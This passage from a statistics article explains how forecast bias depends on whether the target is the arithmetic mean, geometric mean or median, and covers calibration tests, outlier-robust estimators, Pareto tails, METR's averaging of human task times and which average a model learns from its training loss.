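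The result holds only for someone who accepts the loss function. A buyer who cares about total cost has no reason to want the estimate centred on the log scale. The proof also compares an estimate only with shifted copies of itself, so it does not show that a quasi-unbiased estimate beats all others. A slightly biased estimate that varies less between samples can have a lower expected loss, because two of the three terms above are variances.

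### Testing for bias

The standard test of mean-unbiasedness comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts,

y = a + b x + residual,

and test whether a = 0 and b = 1. If both hold, the average outcome at each forecast level equals the forecast. If the evaluator rejects the joint hypothesis, separate tests show whether the average level or the slope is at fault.

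The regression also divides the mean squared error into three parts: the square of the mean error, a part due to a slope other than 1, and a residual that no straight-line correction can remove. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the method to business forecasts of the American economy for 1953 to 1963. In most cases they rejected the joint hypothesis, mainly because the forecasters had underestimated consumption and gross national product (GNP). In forecast set E, predicted GNP averaged $447.3 billion while actual GNP averaged $458.1 billion, and this shortfall accounted for 39% of the set's mean squared error.

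A regression in original units is a valid test only for forecasts of the arithmetic mean. If a forecaster gives the correct median for many lognormal quantities with σ = 1, the average outcome is 1.65 times the forecast at every level. The expected slope is therefore 1.65, and an evaluator with enough data will reject the forecasts. If the evaluator regresses ln y on ln x instead, the expected intercept is 0 and the expected slope 1.

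Forecasts of the median can be tested by counting how many outcomes exceed them. If 100 independent outcomes each have an even chance of exceeding their forecasts, between 40 and 60 will do so about 96% of the time. If the forecasts are arithmetic means and σ = 1, the expected number is 31.

To check forecasts of the geometric mean for bias, the evaluator averages ln(x/y) and compares this average with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the log ratios divided by the square root of their number. The exponential of the average is the typical factor by which the forecasts are too high or too low.

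Skewness makes bias harder to detect in forecasts of the arithmetic mean than in forecasts of the geometric mean. With 25 outcomes from the example distribution, the standard error of the mean error is 43. A forecast of 100 is 64.9 below the arithmetic mean, or 1.5 standard errors, so an evaluator will often miss the bias. On the log scale, the standard error is 0.2, and a forecast of 164.9 is 0.5 above the geometric mean, or 2.5 standard errors.

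With enough data, the mean test can be decisive. Fissler and colleagues used about 82,000 workers' compensation claims to fit and test several models, keeping a quarter for testing. The average test claim was 13,025. One model used least squares on the logarithms of the claims and then took the exponential of its predictions. Its mean error was −11,049, so its predictions averaged about 15% of the average claim. Premiums set from them would cover only a small part of the claims. This shows that the model is biased as a forecast of the arithmetic mean. But its predictions estimate the geometric mean, and the mean error does not show how well they do that.

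### Calibration overall and calibration within groups

Forecasts can be right on average because errors in different groups cancel. Another set of GNP forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, labelled G, averaged $459.9 billion, close to the average outcome of $458.1 billion. But its fitted line had an intercept of 32.5 and a slope of 0.925. On that line, a forecast of $400 billion corresponds to an average outcome of $402.5 billion, and a forecast of $550 billion to $541.3 billion. The slope's departure from 1 accounted for 55% of the set's mean squared error, and the mean error for under 5%.

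A stricter requirement is that forecasts be unbiased at each forecast level, not just overall. Across all the occasions when the forecast is x, the mean, median or geometric mean of the outcomes, whichever is being forecast, should also be x. Fissler and colleagues call this auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin say users can take such forecasts at face value, and they check for this property with a reliability diagram. For forecasts of the mean, the diagram plots the average outcome at each forecast level against the forecast, and calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. For forecasts of the median or geometric mean, the diagram plots that quantity instead of the average.

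Conditional calibration is stricter still and requires the forecast to equal the target given all the information available about the case. The simplest model that Fissler and colleagues tested predicts 13,001, the average training claim, for everyone. Its mean error on the test claims was −24, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since it issues only one forecast, it also passes the check at each forecast level. But it is not conditionally calibrated, because its forecast is too low for women and too high for men. Women's claims contributed −934 to the mean error and men's +910, so the two almost cancelled.

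In one common case, the overall check also establishes calibration at each forecast level. Suppose the outcome y is the forecast x multiplied by a random ratio r that is independent of x. Then E[y] = E[x]E[r], so mean-unbiasedness overall requires E[r] = 1, and the average outcome at each forecast level equals the forecast. Similar arguments cover the median and the geometric mean. Gneiting and Resin prove the corresponding result for errors independent of the forecast. The overall check can mislead when the ratio changes with size, for example if a company is too optimistic only about its largest projects.

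In insurance pricing, *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) distinguishes global unbiasedness, where total premiums cover expected total losses, from calibration within each price group. Without the latter, customers in one group systematically pay for the losses of another.

Wüthrich also shows that even the arithmetic mean is ambiguous until the insurer chooses the weights. Suppose one policy runs for a year and produces losses of 300, while another runs for half a year and produces losses of 50. Their annual rates are 300 and 100, which average 200. A premium of 200 a year would collect 300 in total, but the losses are 350. Weighting each rate by the length of the policy gives 350/1.5, or 233.3 a year, which covers the losses exactly. The unweighted average can also be too high. Drivers often end a policy after an accident because they replace the car, so short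 policies can have high annual rates.

### Optimal bias

A forecaster should sometimes deliberately choose a value other than the arithmetic mean. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) studies forecasts for people who lose more from an error in one direction than from an equal error in the other. Suppose each unit of shortfall costs a shop $3 and each unit of excess stock costs $1. Raising the forecast by one unit saves $3 if demand turns out higher and costs $1 if it turns out lower. The expected saving equals the expected cost when demand has a 75% chance of being below the forecast, so the best forecast is the 75% quantile.

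How far the best forecast is from the mean depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the shop should forecast 113.5. If the standard deviation is 40, it should forecast 127. Christoffersen and Diebold warn that a fixed adjustment based on average volatility can do worse in calm periods than no adjustment. If the shop always adds 13.5 to the mean and the standard deviation falls to 5, its expected cost is 13.5. Forecasting the mean would have an expected cost of 8.0, and the best forecast, 103.4, would have an expected cost of 6.4.

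For skewed quantities, the best forecast can differ from the mean even when the two costs are equal. In the example distribution, equal costs make the median the best forecast, 64.9 below the mean. The shop's costs of 3 and 1 give a best forecast of 196.3, which is 31.4 above the mean.

The phrase "optimal bias" still defines bias relative to the arithmetic mean. Christoffersen and Diebold also analyse the linex loss, e^(c(y − x)) − c(y − x) − 1, which for positive c grows exponentially for forecasts that are too low and roughly linearly for forecasts that are too high. For normal distributions, the best forecast under this loss is the mean plus c/2 times the variance, which they describe as biased. But the best forecast always satisfies E[e^(cy)] = e^(cx), which is Gorajek's condition for quasi-unbiasedness with f(y) = e^(cy), so it is unbiased on the exponential scale.

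### Reports of bias that name no target

An evaluator who reports only that forecasts were "biased low by 39%" could be describing either perfect forecasts of the example distribution's median or forecasts of its mean that were 39% too low. To interpret the report, a reader needs to know whether the forecasters were aiming for the mean, the median or something else, and how the evaluator measured and weighted the errors.

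The target matters much less when the outcomes vary little. The GNP forecasts in set E were 2.4% too low on average. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.05, the median is only about 0.1% below the mean, so forecasting the median could not explain a shortfall of that size.

Surveys often don't specify whether people should forecast the mean, the median or the mode (the most likely value). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, asks people, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers. For each of the three targets, they tested whether the identification function was unrelated to information that respondents already had. The mode has no known identification function for continuous outcomes, so they used an approximation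 that approaches the mode as the data grow. They rejected the answers as forecasts of the mean and of the median, but not as forecasts of the mode.

The same tests gave a different result for the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of American economic growth, which were consistent with the mean but not with the median or mode. Failing to reject the mode does not prove that respondents report it, and the result can depend on which information the researchers include in the test. When a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, median and mode are equal, so no test can tell which one a forecaster reports.

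Some forecasts fail whichever target the evaluator assumes. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the answers of younger respondents with below-median incomes were not rational forecasts of the mean, the median, the mode or any weighted average of the three.

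## How extreme observations move each estimate

A forecaster usually has to estimate the chosen average from past outcomes. One extreme outcome can change the estimate enormously or not at all, depending on which average it is. This section covers the simplest case, a list of numbers. Later sections cover how outliers affect fitted models and the scores of rival forecasts.

Suppose a clerk who copies the example sample types 50,000 instead of 500, or 0.2 instead of 20.

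| Sample | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 151.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 entered as 50,000 | 5,652 | 167 | 100 |
| 20 entered as 0.2 | 149.5 | 60 | 100 |

The first error makes the arithmetic mean 11 times as large as the largest correct value. The second barely changes the arithmetic mean, because a positive value of 20 can fall by at most 20, which lowers the mean of nine values by at most 2.2. Each error changes one value by a factor of 100, so each changes the geometric mean by a factor of 1.67, the ninth root of 100. The geometric mean is therefore sensitive to both very large and very small values. As an outcome approaches zero, so does the geometric mean, because the outcome's logarithm falls without limit.

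### Influence functions and breakdown points

The influence function measures how sensitive an estimate is to an outcome of size y. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as the first derivative of the estimate. Replacing a small share t of the distribution with outcomes equal to y changes the estimate, and the influence of y is that change divided by t, in the limit as t shrinks to zero.

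Mixing in a small probability t of an outcome y changes the arithmetic mean from m to (1 − t)m + ty. The influence of y, which is the change per unit of t, is therefore y − m. For a geometric mean G, the mean logarithm changes by t ln(y/G), so G changes by about tG ln(y/G) and the influence is G ln(y/G). For a median M, adding probability t above M moves the median up past a further t/2 of the probability, a distance of about t/(2f(M)), where f(M) is the density of outcomes at the median. The influence is 1/(2f(M)) for every y above the median and −1/(2f(M)) for every y below it.

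The next table gives the influence of four outcomes on estimates from the example distribution.

| Outcome y | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −164 | −461 | −125 |
| 10 | −155 | −230 | −125 |
| 1,000 | +835 | +230 | +125 |
| 10,000 | +9,835 | +461 | +125 |

Dividing the influence by the sample size approximates the effect of adding one observation. If a sample has 100 outcomes, adding an outcome of 10,000 raises the arithmetic mean by about 97, the geometric mean by about 5 and the median by about 1. Adding an outcome of 1 instead lowers the geometric mean by about 5 and the arithmetic mean by less than 2.

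Davies and Gather define the breakdown point for a finite sample as the smallest share of the observations whose replacement can move the estimate without limit. For the median of n values, it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down if necessary, divided by n, so five of the nine values in the example sample have to be wrong. For the arithmetic and geometric means, one wrong value is enough. If the data are positive, that value can move the arithmetic mean without limit only upwards, but it can also push the geometric mean towards zero.

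The median can move even though it has a high breakdown point. If the clerk enters each of the four smallest values in the example sample as 50,000, the median rises from 100 to 500, the largest of the correctly entered values.

### Precision when the data contain no errors

The influence function also shows how precise each estimate is when every value is correct. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is about the average squared influence divided by the number of outcomes. For lognormal data this gives the following standard errors, each as a fraction of the quantity that the estimate targets:

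- arithmetic mean: √(e^(σ²) − 1)/√n
- geometric mean: σ/√n
- median: σ√(π/2)/√n, or about 1.25σ/√n

Setting each expression to 0.1 gives the sample size needed for a standard error of 10%.

| σ | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 25 | 39 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 | 157 |
| 2 | 5,360 | 400 | 628 |

On lognormal data, the median always needs 57% more outcomes than the geometric mean for the same precision. The arithmetic mean needs fewer outcomes than the median while σ is below about 0.92, but the number it needs grows exponentially in σ² and soon becomes by far the largest of the three. At σ = 2, it needs 5,360 outcomes for a standard error of 10%, and even then it is less reliable than that figure suggests. The distribution of the sample mean is still strongly skewed, so most samples give a value below the true mean and a few give one far above it.

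The geometric mean loses its advantage over the median when the logarithms have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In 1960, Tukey mixed standard normal observations with a small share from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. Hampel's 1973 survey, *Robust Estimation*, reports that a 10% share reduces the efficiency of the mean to about 70%, meaning that the lowest achievable variance is about 70% of the mean's variance. If the logarithms of the outcomes follow this mixture, with σ = 1 for the main part, the geometric mean and the median both need about 180 outcomes for a standard error of 10%.

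### Finney's estimator of the arithmetic mean

A buyer who needs the arithmetic mean cannot switch to the geometric mean because it is easier to estimate. But if the data are lognormal, there is a more precise way to estimate the arithmetic mean than averaging the outcomes. Gou and Tamhane (2015), in *Estimation of a parametric function associated with the lognormal distribution*, describe the sample mean as unbiased but inefficient, as well as sensitive to extreme observations. In 1941 Finney found an unbiased alternative that uses only the mean and the variance s² of the n logarithms. It multiplies the sample's geometric mean by a correction factor g(t), where t = (1 − 1/n)s²/2 and

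g(t) = 1 + t + [m/(m + 2)] t²/2! + [m²/((m + 2)(m + 4))] t³/3! + …, with m = n − 1.

As the sample grows, g(t) approaches e^t, which matches the lognormal formula for the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. In small samples, e^t is too large on average, because s² varies from sample to sample and the exponential function curves upwards. With ten outcomes and σ = 2, estimates that use e^t average 65% too high. Finney's series removes this bias exactly. Gou and Tamhane cite a 1998 proof by Shen that no other unbiased estimator has a lower variance when the data are lognormal.

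In large samples, the relative variance of Finney's estimator is about (σ² + σ⁴/2)/n. For a 10% standard error, it therefore requires about 150 outcomes at σ = 1 and about 1,200 at σ = 2, while the sample mean requires 172 and 5,360.

Estimates of the arithmetic mean are still inaccurate when the sample is small and σ is large. For a lognormal distribution with median 1 and σ = 2, the arithmetic mean is 7.4. With ten outcomes, the root mean squared error is about 17 for the sample mean and 10 for Finney's estimator, both larger than the error of 7.4 from always estimating zero. In simulations by Gou and Tamhane, the version with e^t had an error of about 50, while estimators with a smaller correction had errors of about 5. The smaller correction makes those estimates too low on average, which matters when they are used to set a budget.

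The gain also depends on the data being lognormal. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 100, Finney's estimator approaches 128 as the sample grows. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.2 and mean 6.0, it approaches 3.3. The sample mean approaches the true mean in both cases.

Finney's estimator can even rise when an observation falls. It gives 152.6 for the example sample, close to the arithmetic mean of 151.7. If the clerk enters 20 as 0.2, the geometric mean falls, but the variance of the logarithms rises from 0.99 to 5.2 and Finney's estimate jumps to about 420. Under the lognormal assumption, a very small outcome is evidence of a wide distribution, which must also have very large outcomes.

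### Recording errors and genuine extremes

The right response to an extreme value depends on whether the value is correct. If 50,000 is a typing error, the mean of 5,652 is wrong and the clerk should correct the entry. If a project really cost 50,000, the company paid 50,865 for nine projects and 5,652 is the correct mean. The median of 100 still describes a typical project, but nine times the median would cover less than 2% of the bill.

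The company can usually check the invoice to find out whether an extreme value is an error. A rule that rejects improbable values depends on the assumed tail of the distribution. An outcome at least 500 times the median has a probability of about 1 in 4 billion under the example distribution, but about 1 in 3,500 under a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 1.2.

Whether extreme observations are errors or genuine can also change the quantity the forecaster is trying to estimate. Suppose 90% of outcomes come from the example distribution and 10% from a lognormal distribution with the same median but σ = 3. The arithmetic mean to estimate is 164.9 if the outcomes from the wider distribution are recording errors, and 1,049 if they are genuine. The median and the geometric mean are 100 in both cases, because the mixture is symmetric on a log scale.

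### Trimming, Winsorising and Huber estimation

Several standard methods limit the effect of outliers without anyone inspecting them. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the values and averages the rest. A Winsorised mean instead replaces each of those extreme values with the nearest remaining one, then averages them all. Huber's method minimises a penalty that is quadratic for errors up to a chosen size c and linear for larger ones. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* notes that Huber's estimate approaches the mean as c becomes very large and the median as c approaches zero.

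All these methods estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution, but each estimates a different quantity when the distribution is skewed. In large samples from the example distribution, they approach different values.

| Method | Value approached |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 164.9 |
| Winsorised mean, 10% at each end | 137.7 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% at each end | 134.9 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 123.6 |
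| Huber's method, c = 100 | 115.0 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% at each end | 107.3 |
| Median | 100 |

The top tenth of outcomes makes up 39% of the expected total, and the bottom tenth about 1%. Trimming equal numbers of outcomes from both ends therefore removes far more of the total from the top. As the sample grows, the trimmed mean converges to 123.6, well below the distribution's mean of 164.9.

Trimming is safer on the log scale if the forecaster wants the geometric mean or the median. When the logarithms are symmetrically distributed, the exponential of their trimmed mean approaches 100 no matter how much the analyst trims.

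### Median-of-means

Some newer methods resist extreme values and still approach the arithmetic mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) focuses on one called median-of-means. The analyst divides the data into groups at random, takes the arithmetic mean of each and reports the median of those means.

For example, the nine values might fall into the groups (20, 125, 200), (40, 100, 500) and (50, 80, 250). The group means are 115, 213.3 and 126.7, so the estimate is their median, 126.7. If the clerk enters 500 as 50,000, the second group's mean rises to 16,713 but the estimate stays at 126.7. Two such errors in different groups would make the estimate far too high.

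Lugosi and Mendelson prove an error bound that requires only a finite variance. If each group has m values and the outcomes have standard deviation s, a group mean has standard deviation s/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a group mean is more than 2s/√m from the true mean is at most 1/4. The median of k group means can be that far off only if at least half of the group means are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). With about 8 ln(1/δ) groups, the error is therefore at most s√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the total number of values.

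The corresponding bound for the sample mean is s√(1/(nδ)), which can't be much improved without further assumptions. At a failure probability δ of 1 in 100, the sample mean has the smaller bound, 10s/√n compared with 12s/√n for median-of-means. At 1 in a million, the bounds are 1,000s/√n for the sample mean and 21s/√n for median-of-means, which then needs 111 groups. Median-of-means therefore protects against rare, very large errors, but it needs a lot of data.

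Skew still affects the median of group means, because the means of small groups are skewed to the right and their median lies below the true mean. For the example distribution, the estimate is about 1% too low on average with groups of 100 outcomes. With groups of one, the estimate is the median of the outcomes, which is 39% too low.

Lugosi and Mendelson also analyse a form of Winsorising that ties the cut-offs to the sample size, which avoids a fixed change in what is being estimated. The analyst splits the data into two halves, takes the cut-offs from the first, applies them to the second and averages the result. For 95% confidence, the cut-offs are roughly the 27th lowest and 27th highest values of the first half, however large that half is. As the sample grows, the share of values changed shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the arithmetic mean. They also cover Catoni's estimator,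 in which large errors count only logarithmically, on a scale that widens as the sample grows.

### Pareto tails

Even these methods can converge slowly on data from Pareto distributions. When the tail exponent is 1.2, the arithmetic mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a version of the median-of-means guarantee for such cases and prove that no estimator can have a much better one. At this tail exponent, halving the guaranteed error takes at least 64 times as much data.

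The sample mean is usually too low because much of the true mean comes from outcomes that most samples do not contain. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the largest fraction q of outcomes contributes q^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. For α = 1.2, the top thousandth contributes 32% and the top millionth 10%. For the example lognormal distribution, the top thousandth contributes only 1.8%. About 37% of samples of 1,000 outcomes contain nothing from the top thousandth. For the Pareto distribution, the means of those samples average 4.1, while the true mean is 6.0. Rare samples with a huge outcome have means far above 6.0, so the sample mean is unbiased even though it is usually too low.

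Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) estimates that it takes 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 to get a mean as stable as that of 30 normal observations. With α of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth, it takes more than a billion additional observations.

An alternative is to estimate the tail exponent and calculate the mean from it. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does this for wars with more than 10,000 victims. It estimates that the true mean is three to four times the sample average, and 96% of these conflicts are below the mean. The fitted tail exponent is about 0.53. A pure Pareto distribution with that exponent would have no finite mean, but the mean here is finite because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Taleb argues that this method is more reliable than the raw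 average because estimates of the tail exponent stabilize much faster than averages do.

That is true of α itself, but small errors in α become large errors in the mean when α is close to 1. With 100 observations and a true α of 1.2, the standard error of the usual estimate is 0.12. An estimate one standard error too high gives a mean of 4.1, and one that is one standard error too low gives 13.5. Like Finney's estimator, the method also assumes a particular shape, in this case for outcomes larger than any in the data.

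When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. It is the integral of y × αy^(−α−1) from 1 to infinity, and for α = 1 the integral up to a limit L is ln L, which grows without bound. Sample averages therefore tend to rise as data accumulate, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in sample size when α = 1. Estimates of the median and the geometric mean still converge as usual.

### METR's averages of human completion times

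For most of its software tasks, the research non-profit METR takes the duration to be the geometric mean of successful human completion times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human completion times to define an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

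*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made only about four attempts at each task, and that METR used an expert's value for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid measurement for them. In January 2026 METR estimated that using arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%.

The lognormal formulas give almost the same figure. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) modelled each attempt's time as the task's true duration multiplied by lognormal noise with σ = 0.78, so that about 80% of attempts are within a factor of three of the true duration. Over many attempts, the arithmetic mean would be e^(σ²/2), or 1.36, times the geometric mean. For n attempts the expected ratio is e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)), which is 1.26 for four attempts. It is lower because a small sample often includes none of the slowest attempts.

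The geometric mean suits METR, which needs a typical logarithm because it fits a curve that predicts a model's success from the logarithm of a task's duration. The geometric mean is also less affected than the arithmetic mean by a distracted participant. If three people finish a task in one hour and a fourth takes ten, the arithmetic mean is 3.25 hours and the geometric mean is 1.78. The median would be one hour, but it is a little less precise than the geometric mean if the noise is lognormal. With four attempts, the logarithm of the median has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the right choice for an employer who wants to know how many hours to pay for.

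Switching to arithmetic means would have little effect on METR's main finding. If every duration rose by 25%, every time horizon would rise by 25% and the growth rate would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a 25% increase equals a little over two months of progress. The increase would not be quite uniform, because task durations that are expert estimates would stay the same.

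Errors in the durations themselves can matter more. METR notes that the longest durations in the data are probably overestimates, since noise is more likely to have lengthened them than shortened them. When it capped all durations at eight hours, a one-sided form of Winsorising, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

Leaving out failed attempts shortens the durations. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

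A median can include failed attempts without a model of how long they would have taken. Suppose three people finish in 2, 3 and 5 hours and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.1 hours. The median of all four is 4 hours, however long the fourth person would have needed. But if that person gave up because of a broken computer, 4 hours is too high an estimate.

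## Which average a fitted model learns

Forecasters often fit a model that turns inputs, such as a project's size or a patient's test results, into a forecast. The training loss, which is the scoring function that the fit minimises on past cases, determines which average the model learns.

### From training loss to target

Let z be the inputs and f(z) the model's forecast. The expected penalty over all cases is an average of averages:

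E[S(f(z), y)] = E_z[ E[S(f(z), y) | z] ].

The inner expectation covers only cases with the same inputs z. If the model is flexible enough to fit each f(z) separately, the total expected loss is smallest when every f(z) is the best forecast for the cases with that z. With plenty of data, such a model therefore learns the arithmetic mean of y for each z if it is trained with squared error, and the median if it is trained with absolute error.

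A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same forecast. The table shows the forecast for a leaf that contains the nine values of the example sample.

| Training loss | Target | Forecast for the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Arithmetic mean | 151.7 |
| Poisson loss, m − y ln m | Arithmetic mean | 151.7 |
| Gamma loss, ln m + y/m | Arithmetic mean | 151.7 |
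| Squared error of the logarithms | Geometric mean | 100 |
| Absolute error, or absolute error of the logarithms | Median | 100 |
| Pinball loss at 75% | 75% quantile | 200 |

The Poisson and gamma losses come from the likelihoods of the Poisson and gamma distributions, but both are consistent for the arithmetic mean whatever the distribution. The average Poisson loss changes with the fitted value m at the rate 1 − ȳ/m, where ȳ is the mean outcome, and the average gamma loss changes at the rate 1/m − ȳ/m². Both rates are zero at m = ȳ. As Santos Silva and Winkelmann (2024) explain in *Misspecified exponential regressions*, such methods recover the right curve for the mean if the model assumes the right form for that curve, even if the rest of the assumed distribution is wrong.

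Absolute error can also be derived from a likelihood. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) does this by assuming Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than normal noise. The result for squared error of the logarithms is the one Tofallis proved for regressions on the log ratio.

The pinball loss generalises absolute error. For a quantile τ, the loss is τ per unit when the forecast is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high, so τ = 0.75 matches the shop whose shortfalls cost three times as much as its excess stock. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of a network provider that promises no interruption longer than a minute on 99% of days. The provider needs the 99% quantile of each day's longest interruption, so it should train its model on the pinball loss with τ = 0.99.

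Neural networks follow the same rule, but the median may not be unique. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) considers outcomes that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Squared error gives a forecast of ½, a value that never occurs. Under absolute error, every forecast from 0 to 1 is equally good, although trained networks usually settle near the middle. The forecasting model Chronos instead learns probabilities for a set of possible values, from which a user can calculate the mean, the median or any other target.

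The gap between these targets depends on the skew that remains once the inputs are known. Suppose the logarithms of house prices have a standard deviation of 1, and a model's inputs explain 90% of their variance. The remaining standard deviation is 0.32, so the mean price for given inputs is 5% above the median, compared with 65% for all houses together.

### The pull of one observation

Many models of positive quantities use a log link, in which the inputs determine η, the logarithm of the fitted value m. For a trend over time t, η might be a + bt. The fitted value m = e^η is always positive. The pull of one observation is the rate at which its penalty falls as η rises, so a positive pull draws the curve up at that point and a negative pull draws it down. At the best fit, the pulls add up to zero, and so do the pulls multiplied by t.

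The chain rule gives the pull for each loss, apart from constant factors:

- Least squares: the loss (y − m)²/2 has pull m(y − m), because m itself changes at the rate m as η rises.
- Poisson: the loss m − y ln m has pull y − m.
- Gamma: the loss ln m + y/m has pull y/m − 1, or (y − m)/m.
- Least squares on logarithms: the loss (ln y − η)²/2 has pull ln(y/m).
- Median regression on logarithms: the loss |ln y − η| has pull +1 if y is above m and −1 if it is below.

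The next table gives the pull of outcomes ten times and one tenth of the fitted value. Pulls can be compared only within a row, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes every pull in its row but not the fit.

| Method | Pull | m = 100, y = 1,000 | m = 100, y = 10 | m = 1,000, y = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, log link | m(y − m) | +90,000 | −9,000 | +9,000,000 |
| Poisson, log link | y − m | +900 | −90 | +9,000 |
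| Gamma, log link | (y − m)/m | +9 | −0.9 | +9 |
| Least squares on logarithms | ln(y/m) | +2.30 | −2.30 | +2.30 |
| Median regression on logarithms | sign of y − m | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Least squares, Poisson and gamma all target the arithmetic mean, so with each, an outcome ten times the fitted value pulls the fit up ten times as hard as an outcome a tenth of it pulls the fit down. They differ in how the pull depends on the fitted value. When the fitted value rises from 100 to 1,000, the same tenfold miss pulls 100 times as hard under least squares, 10 times as hard under Poisson and equally hard under gamma. If every observation has the same fitted value, as in a leaf of a tree, this difference cancels and the three methods give the same fit.

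Least squares on logarithms gives the two misses equal and opposite pulls. The pull grows slowly for large outcomes but without limit as an outcome approaches zero, whereas the downward pull under gamma never exceeds 1. In median regression, the size of a miss does not affect its pull.

The dependence on m makes least squares unreliable for quantities whose scatter grows with their size, because the largest fitted values then have the noisiest outcomes and get the most weight. Santos Silva and Tenreyro warn that the method can be too imprecise to be useful in practice.

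### An exponential trend with one extreme value

Suppose a product's sales in six successive months are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. All five methods fit the curve that doubles every month and forecast 640 for the seventh month. Changing one value by a factor of ten gives very different forecasts:

| Method | Second value 200, not 20 | Last value 3,200, not 320 | Last value 32, not 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
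| Least squares, log link | 451 | 61,015 | 112 |
| Poisson, log link | 369 | 21,608 | 144 |
| Gamma, log link | 346 | 4,780 | 250 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 471 | 2,971 | 138 |
| Median regression on logarithms | 640 | 640 | 640 |

When the last value is too high, it largely determines the least-squares curve. The fitted sales grow 19-fold every month and pass close to the last two values, 160 and 3,200. The fitted value for the first month is about 0.001, compared with an actual value of 10, because a miss of ten units adds far less to the sum of squares than a miss of hundreds. The monthly growth factor is 7.2 with a Poisson fit, 3.0 with a gamma fit and 2.8 with least squares on logarithms.

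An extremely high value early in the series lowers the forecast, because it raises the start of the curve and makes growth look slower. Here the gamma fit moves furthest from 640, with a growth factor of 1.36. Gamma gives the same weight to a given percentage error at every level, so it follows the early months more closely than least squares or Poisson does. Least squares, which is the most sensitive to an error in the last month, forecasts 451.

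The last two columns also show that, for gamma and for least squares with a log link, a tenfold error in the last month distorts the forecast more when the error is high than when it is low. The gamma forecast becomes 7.5 times too high or 2.6 times too low, and the forecast from least squares with a log link becomes 95 times too high or 5.7 times too low. For least squares on logarithms, the factor is 4.6 in both directions.

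Median regression forecasts 640 every time because the other five values lie exactly on the doubling curve. With ordinary scatter the forecast would move a little, and the method fails if enough of the recent values are wrong. If the last two values are both ten times too high, it forecasts about 11,400.

As with the averages of a single list, this stability helps if the 3,200 is a typing error and hurts if sales really jumped.

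### When the curve has the wrong shape

With enough data, the least-squares, Poisson and gamma fits approach the same curve if the mean is an exponential function of the inputs. If it isn't, they approach different curves, even when the data contain no extreme values. Santos Silva and Winkelmann show that each method then finds the exponential curve with the smallest weighted squared distance from the true mean, and that the weights differ between methods. Least squares fits best where the fitted values are large, and gamma fits best where they are small.

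Santos Silva and Winkelmann illustrate this with a true mean of 0.01 × z^1.5, where z is a single input. When z is normally distributed around 200 with a standard deviation of 40, all three exponential curves approximate the true mean well near 200. Far from 200, least squares is closer to it at high values of z and gamma at low values, with Poisson in between. Each method also fits better where the data are denser, so a different sample of inputs would give a different curve. They conclude that when the methods disagree markedly, an analyst should choose among them by the region where accuracy matters most.

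Two losses with the same target can therefore lead to different models. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) cites Patton (2020) for the general point that the choice of loss matters even more when a model is misspecified.

### Length of stay in intensive care

*Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) describes what to expect when a model is trained on one loss and evaluated on another. If outcomes are skewed, a model trained on absolute error scores better than one trained on squared error when both are evaluated on absolute error, and worse when both are evaluated on squared error.

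Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in the results of *SLICES*, their benchmark for models of intensive-care records. Their models use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict how many more days the patient will stay. The data come from two American databases with about 207,500 stays in total, which the team analysed separately and together. Remaining stays are strongly skewed, with a median of 1.3 to 1.5 days and a mean of 2.7 to 3.4 days, depending on the dataset.

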